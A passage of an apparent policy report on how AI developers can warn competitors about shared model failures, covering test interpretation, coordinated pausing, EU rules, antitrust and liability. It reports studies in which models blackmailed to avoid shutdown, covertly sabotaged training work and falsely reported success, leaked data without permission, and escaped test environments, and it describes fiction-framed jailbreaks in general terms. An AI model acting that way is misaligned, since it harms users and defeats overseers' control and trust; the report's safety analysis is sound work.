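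B will probably use another AI model to judge thousands of answers, and this judge may have the same blind spot. When Kim and colleagues used language models to mark other models' exam answers, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or with the same architecture. If B's judge learned from the faulty grader, it might also rate a dangerous story as harmless. Chemists should check a sample of the answers, including some that the judge passed.

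B can also search past conversations for users who asked for dangerous material as fiction and received it. A single match would show that the flaw is real and that someone has already triggered it. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the flaw is absent, because perhaps nobody tried, B may have deleted the conversations, or the search may have missed them, as Anthropic's first log review missed an incident.

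### How far a test should change B's mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability that B shares the flaw after a test. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose B initially puts the chance at 30%. Its test detects the flaw in 80% of the systems that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. If the test finds the flaw, the probability becomes:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.240 / 0.275 ≈ 87%

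If the test finds nothing, it becomes:

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.060 / 0.725 ≈ 8%

Of 1,000 developers in B's position, 300 would have the flaw. The test would catch it at 240 of them and miss it at 60. Of the 700 without the flaw, the test would clear 665 and raise a false alarm at 35. So 725 developers would get a clean result, and 60 of them would have the flaw.

Now suppose A left out of its notice that the model usually gives the instructions only after several chapters. B tests short stories, and its test catches just 40% of real cases. After a clean result, the probability is:

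(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.180 / 0.845 ≈ 21%

If B would keep selling the model only if the probability of the flaw was below 10%, a negative test result would meet that threshold with the fuller notice but not with the thinner one. The missing detail matters much less if the test is positive, because the probability is then 77% with the thinner notice and 87% with the fuller one, and B would act in either case. Withholding detail therefore most harms recipients whose tests find nothing, because they can't tell whether they are safe.

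B may not realize that its test is weak. If it assumes the test catches 80% of cases, it will estimate the remaining risk at 8% instead of 21%. Running the same short stories again won't help much, because they would miss the flaw for the same reason. Four clean results from independent tests of this quality would reduce the risk to about 6%, but tests based on the same thin notice are unlikely to be independent.

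A could describe the conditions in which the failure appears and how often A's test detects it, which would help B without giving it a working prompt. B could also deliberately train a small model with the faulty grader and see whether its own test detects the resulting failure. Researchers call a model built to have a known flaw a "model organism."

### How often developers share a failure

The 30% starting figure, which statisticians call a prior, strongly affects the answer. The table uses the same 5% false-alarm rate throughout.

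| Chance of sharing the flaw before testing | After a positive result (80% detection) | After a negative result (80% detection) | After a negative result (40% detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 2% | 7% |
| 30% | 87% | 8% | 21% |
| 60% | 96% | 24% | 49% |

A developer might take the prior from research on how similar models are, such as Kim and colleagues' study of correlated errors. In its second set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

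But the 60% figure covers only cases where both models failed, so B can't treat it as the chance that its model shares A's flaw. For that, B needs to know how often its model fails when A's does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that models' forecasting errors were far more closely correlated than those of human forecasters, whose correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but neither forecasting errors nor exam answers show whether a model would help an attacker.

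Failures common to every model can be rare. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, just over 1% of the more than 12,000 asked. Even on those questions, the models didn't always choose the same wrong answer.

Anthropic's 2025 research on what it called agentic misalignment is closer to B's problem because it concerned harmful behaviour. The company tested 16 models from several developers as agents in fictional dilemmas, including one where a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Models from across the industry sometimes chose blackmail or other harmful actions, such as corporate espionage, so developers had good reason to test for this behaviour even if they had never seen it.

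Results from later models show how hard it would be to turn that finding into a prior. Lynch and colleagues tested 12 models, 20 times each, in a new scenario where an agent at an AI company had to run a training experiment it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, in one case by replacing the key data with zeros and reporting success. Kimi K2.6 took a covert action in one run, and the other ten models took none in 200 runs.

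However, all 12 models sometimes interfered with the experiment without permission, and most of them told the team. A developer using this experiment to estimate how likely its own model is to share the failure would first have to decide whether the warning was about secret sabotage, which two of the models committed, or acting without permission, which all of them did. Lynch and colleagues had also searched for situations that would produce bad behaviour, refining this one mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so their results don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

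B will learn more from comparing its system with A's. If both companies licensed the same grader, B's prior that it has the same problem should be close to 100%. If chemists marked all of B's practice answers by hand, the prior should be much lower. Similarity between the models may not matter at all when the cause lies outside them. The four developers whose models broke out of Irregular's tests shared a supplier and, as Constantin reported, a single issue in its test environment.

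### Common mistakes in reading the result

Suppose B's model does produce the instructions. B could train it on examples of refusing such requests, run the test again and see no failures, but that alone would not show that B had removed the cause. Kutasov and colleagues tried a repair of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful option in an average of 22% of runs across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15%.

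Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate of bad behaviour on the test to about 3%, and a larger set of examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on situations so close to the test didn't reduce bad behaviour in a separate automated audit, so it had made the problem harder to detect without removing most of it. The researchers got an equally good test score with about 1/28 as much material by training on conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. That model also did better on a broader assessment.

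Later models' good test scores may partly reflect training on similar situations. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had achieved perfect scores on the agentic misalignment tests. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the two released models that Anthropic had trained on situations resembling those tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

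Kutasov and colleagues thought it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak. But B may not know whether its problem is narrow, so it should withhold some of its tests from the engineers making the fix and run them only afterwards.

A failure to reproduce A's result can mislead B too. If B tries a prompt 20 times and never gets a dangerous answer, the true rate of dangerous answers could still plausibly be as high as about 15%. After n clean runs, rates of up to about 3/n remain plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. B would need about 300 clean runs to bring this down to 1%, and even 1% could mean many dangerous answers from a model with millions of users. This calculation also covers only the prompts B tried.

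Passing a published test is especially weak evidence that a model lacks a vulnerability, because the model may have learned about the test during training. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's blackmail and espionage scenarios to see whether a new way of prompting would reduce the bad behaviour. In the espionage scenario, every model refused with or without the new prompting. The researchers had decided in advance that if no model misbehaved, they would report that the scenarios couldn't measure their method, not that the method had failed. They concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

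Models can also suspect that they are being tested. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sabotage scenario might be a test. It sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion didn't reliably make it behave better. B still can't assume that another model would behave the same way with a real user as it does in a test.

Even if B reproduces the behaviour, A's explanation may not apply to B's model, because the same behaviour can have different causes. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude's blackmail. Training meant to make the model well behaved might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, or training meant to make the model more capable might have had a bad side effect. They favoured the third explanation, that safety training had left a gap. Nearly all of that training had been ordinary chat without tools,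 so when Claude became an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, probably including science fiction.

They had some evidence for this, because better safety examples and fictional stories about admirable AIs both reduced the misbehaviour, and further training with rewards didn't undo the improvement. But another company's model might blackmail people for one of the other reasons. If that company had already included tools in its safety training, adding more might achieve little.

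Even one model can fail in opposite ways. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assist a fictional founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the model sent investors misleading figures and deleted the record of the payment. In another, it identified the problem and refused to send the notice. In a third, it helped at first, then leaked information to a lawyer and warned investors after the founder told it to stop. A developer that saw only the first run might train the model to be more suspicious of its users, which could make unauthorized leaks more common.

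B can test A's explanation by changing the suspected cause. If B retrains a small model with a corrected grader and the dangerous stories stop, the grader was probably responsible. If the stories continue, B should keep looking for the cause, and A would want to know the result.

### Deciding what to do with the model

A's warning may affect some claims in B's safety case more than others. The claim that the model refuses to help make chemical weapons depends heavily on the grader. B may also have claimed that a separate filter would catch dangerous answers. The warning doesn't affect that claim if B built the filter independently, but B should check it if the filter was trained on the same grader's scores. A claim that B's servers are secure doesn't depend on the grader. B should also check models still in training, since they may be trained with the same grader.

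While it investigates, B can take precautions that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. For example, it might block detailed chemistry in fiction for a week. This would annoy some novelists, but it would make sense even if the chance of the flaw were only 30%, because the possible harm is so great. If the flaw only made the model write bad jokes, B could reasonably wait for the test results.

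If the test finds the flaw, B should keep the restriction until it has corrected the grader, retrained the model and tested it on the prompts B had set aside. If a thorough test finds nothing and the grader looks sound, B can keep the model as it is, but should record how it reached that conclusion. If the notice gave little detail and the test finds nothing, B should ask A for more detail before it removes the restriction.

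When B replies to A, it should state what it inspected, what kinds of prompts it tried, how many times it ran them, and what it found, so that A can judge how much a clean result means.

### Coordinated pausing

None of the exchanges described so far obliges B to do this work. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a stronger arrangement, called coordinated pausing, in which a warning would require a response. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, outlines the steps:

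1. Developers or outside evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers are told and pause development of similar models.
4. The developers investigate the capability and find ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described several versions of a pausing scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or each hire the same auditor and give it the power to require a pause. A government could also make the scheme compulsory.

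The idea has since become more prominent. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic was mainly worried about AI systems that could build their own successors, whereas Alaga and Schuett's pause would begin when a particular model failed a test.

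American antitrust law is a serious obstacle to an agreement to pause. Lawfare explained in March that courts normally weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm to competition, but treat some agreements as illegal whatever their justification. Felstead argues that a formal pausing agreement could be one of these, because competitors would be promising to limit what they produce. Safety might not be an accepted defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

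A company that decides to pause on its own faces little risk under this law, but its competitors could carry on. The version with a shared auditor is easier to defend because each company signs a contract only with the auditor, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Felstead thinks new guidance from the authorities would help. A law requiring developers to stop would largely remove the problem, because they would be obeying the law instead of making a private deal, but he doesn't expect one soon.

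It is also hard to decide which models are similar enough to the flawed one to justify a pause. If the real chance that another company's model shares the flaw is 30%, about seven in ten pauses will be unnecessary. A sensible response is for each developer to end its pause once it has tested for the flaw, which might take days. This would give developers a reason to test quickly but also carelessly, so someone independent should check the testing.

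In the breaches at Irregular, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a test. This weakens another objection critics can raise, that there is no need to stop development because a model is harmless until its developer releases it. Companies might also choose lenient auditors, which common standards could discourage but probably not prevent.

Developers outside the scheme could continue. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A short pause over one specific danger gives those developers much less time to catch up than a general halt would. That makes Alaga and Schuett's scheme easier to defend than the six-month training halt that a 2023 open letter asked of every developer and that none carried out.

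For most flaws, it would be enough to require each recipient to test its model and reply by a deadline, and to pause only if the danger was severe or the test found the flaw. This rule would probably carry less antitrust risk, since a promise to test doesn't limit what a company sells.

### When another company's failure requires a reassessment

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, sets out how companies can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It applies to general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Before selling such a model, a company that has signed the Code must give the European AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

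The company must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses involving "the model or a similar model". A similar model is one that the company assumes, based on public or private information, to have much the same capabilities, tendencies and access to tools. This definition can include other companies' models, so B may have to update its report after a failure at A, and it can use a private notice to decide whether the models are similar.

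B would then have to reassess its model in full, though it could reuse any earlier work that was still valid. If the risks were no longer acceptable, B would have to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. This is close to the procedure B should follow anyway. B would also have to review its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages risk across all its models, if an incident involving a similar model suggested that the risks of one of B's own models had become unacceptable.

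Under the rule, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would probably have counted as a serious incident for other companies with similar models. A's grader is less certain to count. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A dangerous model already on sale seems to qualify, but a flaw that A fixed before release might not. Similarity also depends on the models' capabilities rather than how companies trained them, so a shared grader might not make two models similar.

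Two other parts of the Code could fill this gap. A company must update its report if it learns anything suggesting that its risk assessment was seriously inaccurate, and evidence of a faulty grader could easily suggest this. It must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions in which its explanation would stop being valid. B could write that it will reassess the model if another developer finds a serious fault in a grader of similar design. A's warning would then trigger a reassessment even if no incident had occurred.

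B must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", then give it to the AI Office within five business days. A has firmer deadlines for reporting its own serious incidents, but its first report doesn't have to include the root cause. A can leave that for later reports, the last of which is due 60 days after it has resolved the incident. A sends these reports to the authorities, not to B. The AI Office could pass on what it learned, and the Code requires companies to consider relevant information from the AI Office, but it doesn't require the AI Office to send any.

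Companies that haven't signed the Code can put the same trigger in their own safety frameworks. Its wording matters more than simply having a clause about "new information". A useful trigger would cover failures at other companies, including those found in testing, and would specify who is responsible for reading warnings and how many days are allowed for a first check.

### Showing a confidential notice to an auditor

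An outside auditor who reviews B's decision may need to see A's notice. Suppose B reports that it tested 50 kinds of story and found nothing. An auditor who has read the notice might realize that all the stories were too short. An auditor who hasn't read it could confirm that B ran its tests properly, but couldn't tell whether they were suited to finding the problem A described.

Whether B may share the notice depends on what it has promised A. The label TLP:AMBER+STRICT, for example, would normally bar B from sharing it with an outside auditor. The Frontier Model Forum's published list of permitted uses includes enabling independent evaluations but doesn't make clear whether an evaluator may read the notice itself.

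The European Code doesn't settle this question either. For monitoring after release, it requires companies to give independent evaluators access to the model and, if available, its chain of thought, but not to warnings from competitors. The Code also preserves confidentiality duties to the extent that EU law requires.

The AI Office is in a stronger position than a private auditor because it receives the company's report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires, and the company must explain why it made each update. B would therefore have to give the AI Office a reason for its reassessment, but it might be able to do this by describing the suspected fault without naming A or attaching the notice. EU law protects the confidentiality of what companies send to the AI Office, and B can remove sensitive commercial information from the version it publishes.

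A could avoid most of these difficulties by stating in its notice that recipients may show it to their auditors and regulators in confidence. If A didn't want the auditor to know it had made the mistake, it could supply a second version that left out its name but kept the technical details needed to judge B's test.

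## Why developers withhold or delay warnings

When a developer warns a competitor about a failure, the developer pays for the work and the competitor gets most of the benefit. The developer's engineers have to trace the failure, and its lawyers have to approve the text. The competitor may then end up with a safer product that is easier to sell. The developer therefore needs a reason to write the warning, even when there are no legal or secrecy concerns.

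### The economics of telling a competitor

Suppose companies A and B each find one flaw a year that the other shares. A warning saves the recipient $5 million and costs the sender $2 million in staff time, legal review and lost advantage. The table shows each company's gain in millions of dollars, based on these made-up figures.

| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
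| A stays silent | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to share warnings with the other. If B shares, A gains 3 by sharing too, but 5 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A loses 2 by sharing and nothing by staying silent. A does better by staying silent whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both may stay silent and each miss a gain of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

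When ISACs were still new, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003) that firms can reach the same level of protection for less money by sharing security information. Without a further incentive, however, each firm will try to use the others' findings while withholding its own, and they will all spend too little on security.

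*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), by Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, competitors choose both prices and security spending, and sharing and spending reinforce each other. Sharing is also worth more when the firms' products are close substitutes, as chat models often are. Both papers are mathematical models of ordinary computer security, so they show how incentives could work but don't measure what AI developers do.

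A and B will probably deal with each other for years, and this can change the result. Suppose B shares every year until A first stays silent, then stops for good. Let δ be the value A places on next year's gains compared with this year's, including the chance that the arrangement survives. Sharing every year is worth 3/(1 − δ) to A, while silence brings 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing pays if:

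3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 0.4

More generally, δ must be at least what a company loses by sending a notice divided by what it gains by receiving one. A might lose only 0.5 by sending a jailbreak prompt, so δ could be as low as 0.1. It might lose 4 by sending an account of a training mistake, which would require a δ of 0.8. The same two companies could therefore exchange prompts for years without exchanging the causes of their failures. This would fit the Frontier Model Forum's account of its members' exchanges, which mentions collections of jailbreaks but not causes.

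The calculation also assumes that B notices when A withholds a finding, but B usually doesn't know what A has found. If B discovers only one in four of the findings A withholds, δ must be at least 0.73 instead of 0.4. Evaluators who work with both companies make withholding riskier for A, because they may find the flaw in A's model and learn that A already knew about it. Publishing the number of notices each member sends would also expose members that receive notices but never send any.

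A shared reputation can make a warning worth sending even if B never replies. Suppose a scandal at B would cost A $3 million, because customers would lose trust in all chat models or the government would restrict them. If a $2 million notice would prevent the scandal, A should send it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026, the month it restricted Claude Fable 5, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Developers therefore have some reason to expect restrictions on one company to spread to others. But A may care more about the customers it could gain from B's scandal.

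### Trade secrets

A's description of its grader tells B something about how A trains its models. US and EU law both protect a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A can normally keep this protection if it tells B under a confidentiality agreement, although B's engineers will still know what they read. A loses the protection if it publishes the information.

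B may also be wary of receiving the secret. If B later builds a better grader, A might claim that B copied A's design, even if B's engineers came up with the idea independently. B can reduce this risk by letting only a few safety staff read the notice and keeping a record of what they pass on to the people who build graders.

A's best solution is often to tell B what to test without describing its own methods. For example, A could suggest that B compare the marks its grader gives to plain answers and to stories. B would learn what to look for without learning what data A used or how A built its grader. A warning to check whether graders can read a model's chain of thought reveals even less. Causes like these have little value as secrets, though disclosing them may embarrass A.

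Warning others is harder when the secret method itself causes the failure. Suppose company A has invented a training method that makes its model much better at long tasks but also makes it hide its mistakes. A can hardly tell company B to check for this method without revealing that it exists. An evaluator that works with both companies could add a test for hidden mistakes, but B would then have to look for the cause without A's help.

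### What antitrust law lets competitors exchange

Antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices, dividing up customers or agreeing to limit what they produce. It allows some exchanges of technical information, but an exchange can be illegal if it helps competitors coordinate.

In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that warnings about antitrust law had also made some companies hesitate to share information about cyber threats. The agencies responded with a policy statement that antitrust should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts. The statement concerns technical material such as signs of an attack and ways to block it. It doesn't offer the same reassurance about discussions of prices, costs, customers, output or business plans,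 according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

A's nerve agent prompt and a filter to block it closely resemble the technical material in the 2014 statement. The faulty grader is a little further from that material because it concerns how A designs its product, but A can describe the fault without mentioning prices or plans. Telling B that an unreleased model can break into company networks and will go on sale in March comes much closer to what A shouldn't share. To test its own next model, B needs to know about the capability but not the release date.

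Observers disagree about how much antitrust law discourages AI developers from warning one another. An article in Just Security calls it a central reason for the lack of cooperation. Company lawyers can't quickly approve a researcher's request to contact a competitor, and a formal opinion from the antitrust agencies often takes months. In late 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The writers have a stake in the argument because their organization drafted its own legislation on the subject and advised the sponsors of a current bill.

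Officials are more sceptical. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head offered to meet any developer with a concern, Mondaq reported. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow one.

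Both sides could be right, because a notice can be legal and still take three weeks to get through legal review. Anthropic and Microsoft warned competitors about jailbreaks in 2024 without a special exemption. Antitrust law therefore seems to slow technical warnings more than it prevents them, but it is a bigger obstacle to agreements about releases. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether competitors who jointly slow the rollout of new capabilities need special protection.

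A developer can avoid much of the delay by having its lawyers approve a standard warning form in advance. The form could cover the behaviour, the conditions under which it occurs, the suspected cause and a test for it, and exclude launch dates, prices and customers. An engineer could then fill it in and send it the same day.

The EU's main rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. It exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are no greater than necessary and real competition remains. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, even a one-way disclosure of sensitive commercial information can be illegal. A's standard notice should therefore exclude the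 same things in Europe as in the United States.

### Evidence for a lawsuit

A warning can increase legal risk for both the developer that sends it and the one that receives it. Suppose developer A warns developer B about a flaw their models share, and someone then exploits it in A's model to make a nerve agent. If the victims sue, the dated warning would help their lawyers prove that A knew about the flaw and had time to fix it. B could no longer plead ignorance if it did nothing, so its lawyers might prefer that A had never sent the warning.

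The notice adds less to A's legal risk than it might seem, because A's own test records and internal messages would often prove the same facts, and an American court can order A to hand them over. If the notice repeats legal advice, however, A may, by showing it to B, lose the privilege that normally keeps that advice from the victims' lawyers. American courts don't let victims use a later repair as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix things, but this rule doesn't necessarily cover a notice describing the fault.

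A's lawyers can reduce the danger by limiting the notice to facts and omitting opinions about blame. They may also want to leave out the cause, because "Our grader ignored the content of fiction" is probably the most damaging sentence to have read out in court, although it is also the most useful one A could send to B. A could again send the check without the admission. B would then know where to look, but not how confident A was about the cause.

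### Duties to report

A notice could also lead to trouble with a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum warns that exchanges can trigger reporting duties, and it also worries that short reporting deadlines can force a company to explain a failure before investigating it properly. Anthropic's changing account of its test-environment breaches shows that an early explanation can be wrong.

A developer's duty to report a failure will often come from the failure itself, whether or not the developer warns a competitor. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Warning a competitor doesn't turn a minor flaw into a critical incident, but it leaves evidence of when the developer knew about the flaw. A draft federal law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, could raise the stakes. Lau and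 colleagues reported that it would require the largest developers to report critical incidents and would set penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules.

The recipient has more reason to worry, because under the European Code of Practice, A's notice may oblige B to reassess its model and update its report to the AI Office. Exempting B from this duty would defeat the purpose of the warning. Lawmakers could instead bar regulators from using A's notice to fine A, but still let them investigate the grader and rely on other evidence. If the law protected the underlying facts too, a company could shield any embarrassing fact by mentioning it to a competitor.

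### The 2015 Act

Since 2015, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA 2015) has given American companies legal protection for warnings about cyberattacks. It provides an antitrust exemption and protects attorney-client privilege. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) explains that the law also keeps commercial information confidential when a company shares it with the government. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that it limits how regulators can use what companies share.

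As of early December 2026 the Act was in force, but only until 11 December. Its original ten-year term expired in September 2025, and it lapsed twice before Congress extended it to the end of September 2026. A temporary budget law then extended it into December. Senator Rand Paul had blocked a longer renewal over free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry groups told Congress that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for bugs that AI finds.

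The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations support the extension. The House provision deals with AI used for cybersecurity, so the added definition would not by itself protect warnings about flaws in AI models, such as the one in A's chat model, which helps people make chemical weapons.

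The current Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures," which it defines in terms of protecting information systems and their data from unauthorized efforts to harm them. A jailbreak that makes an AI assistant leak a customer's files could qualify. The nerve agent jailbreak probably doesn't, because the danger is to people, and A's servers and data remain secure. The faulty grader is even less likely to qualify, because A's own engineers caused the problem and there was no attack. A Just Security article likewise concludes that the Act doesn't cover current AI security risks.

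### What the bills of 2026 would change

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would come much closer to protecting A's warning. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information in good faith about six kinds of AI risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a substantial loss of the ability to monitor or control an AI system; theft or dangerous use by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; certain kinds of self-improvement; and vulnerability to unauthorized access.

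The table compares the bill with the 2015 Act by applying each one's definitions to examples from earlier sections. A court might read the definitions differently.

| What A wants to share | 2015 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that makes an AI assistant leak private files | Probably covered | Covered only if it creates one of the six risks |
| The nerve agent prompt | Probably not | Probably covered |
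| The grader that caused the failure | Probably not | Probably covered, if the notice is about the weapons risk |
| An accident that let graders read the chain of thought | Probably not | Covered if it substantially weakened monitoring |
| A model that encourages users' delusions | Probably not | Probably not |

The bill's wording doesn't require an attacker, so it could cover accidents as well as deliberate misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's published categories are less clear about whether they cover training mistakes. The bill seems narrower in the summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), whose examples concern foreign adversaries.

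A could use the exemption without asking permission. Only companies that agree to delay or limit a model would have to notify the Justice Department first. B would need internal controls to keep its staff from using A's information for other purposes. But if someone sued, A would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. That could be hard when a warning also protects profits, as one about model copying does.

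The bill would remove only the antitrust obstacle. Victims could still use A's notice in a lawsuit, A's duties to report would stay the same, and A could still choose to say nothing. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had separately secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but Congress had not finished that bill by the start of December.

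Other proposals concern reports to the government. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would expand incident reporting. These systems could help B if the government passed on what it learned, but B would have to wait for that.

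### Leaks before a repair is ready

A also has to consider that someone at B might leak a working jailbreak. Suppose A needs 60 days to repair its model, and attackers have a 20% chance of discovering the jailbreak on their own in that time. A could immediately send it to five competitors, including B, each with a 1% chance of leaking it. B could then block the jailbreak within ten days.

If A waits until its repair is finished, B's model is exposed for all 60 days, and attackers have a 20% chance of getting the prompt in that time. If A sends the prompt at once, the chance that attackers get it before B blocks it falls to about 8%, even if any leak happens immediately. But A's risk rises from 20% to about 24%, because the prompt could leak while A's model is still unrepaired. A therefore has a reason to wait even when an early warning would make other companies' users much safer.

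A can reduce the conflict by sending the warning in two parts. It could tell B on the first day that fiction defeats its safeguards and suggest how to test for the problem. If B can't reproduce the failure, A could give the exact prompt to a named engineer. A leaked description would still give attackers a hint, but they would have to work out the exact prompt themselves.

Some failure causes, such as the chain-of-thought error, give an attacker no prompt to try, so fear of a leak is a poor reason to delay a warning about them.

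### Developers that nobody tells

Small developers have fewer useful findings to exchange. If a developer shares only with companies that send useful findings back, it will prefer competitors with large testing teams. Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum may then receive no warnings, and they can't count on other companies to pass reports along, since Longpre and colleagues found little sign that companies do this.

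Excluding smaller companies can create a legal problem too. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology firms fear an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Their fear has some basis if a group of large companies shares safety fixes only among its members. The group could address this concern by sending urgent notices to every affected developer it can identify, or by asking CERT/CC to send them, without giving each developer full membership.

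Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to protect. Suppose a small developer, C, released such a model after training it with the same kind of grader as A. C can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the old copies, and a filter on its website doesn't protect copies on other people's computers. Training the old model to refuse wouldn't have solved the problem either, because users can cheaply remove that training, as Just Security points out.

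C would benefit most from a warning before release, when it could still fix the model. A should therefore prioritize developers about to publish a model's weights, if it knows who they are. After release, C can notify companies it knows are using the model and ask sites such as Hugging Face to mark the old version as unsafe, but it can't keep an embargo with thousands of unknown users. A public warning would help careful users replace the model, but attackers would also learn from it which old copies to keep. For a flaw as dangerous as the nerve agent one, C might reasonably publish the replacement and say little about the reason.

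### Which obstacles do the most damage

The table ranks the obstacles by their effect on a notice about A's grader. Those that prevent delivery rank highest, followed by those that remove the diagnosis from the notice, then those that only delay it.

| Rank | Obstacle | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A gains too little from sending the notice | Blocks delivery |
| 2 | B is outside the group, or users of an open model are unknown | Blocks delivery to them |
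| 3 | Fear of lawsuits and reporting duties | Removes the diagnosis, and sometimes blocks delivery |
| 4 | Trade secrets | Remove the diagnosis |
| 5 | Risk of a leak | Delays the notice, usually until A has finished its repair |
| 6 | Antitrust law | Delays the notice while lawyers review it |

Weak incentives rank first because a developer can stay silent without giving a reason if nobody knows it has found anything. Exclusion ranks below them because, although excluded companies also get no warning from the developer, a coordinator or a public notice can still reach some of them. Legal liability ranks above trade secrets because even a carefully worded notice may show that the developer knew about a fault, whereas it can often describe a useful check without revealing a valuable method.

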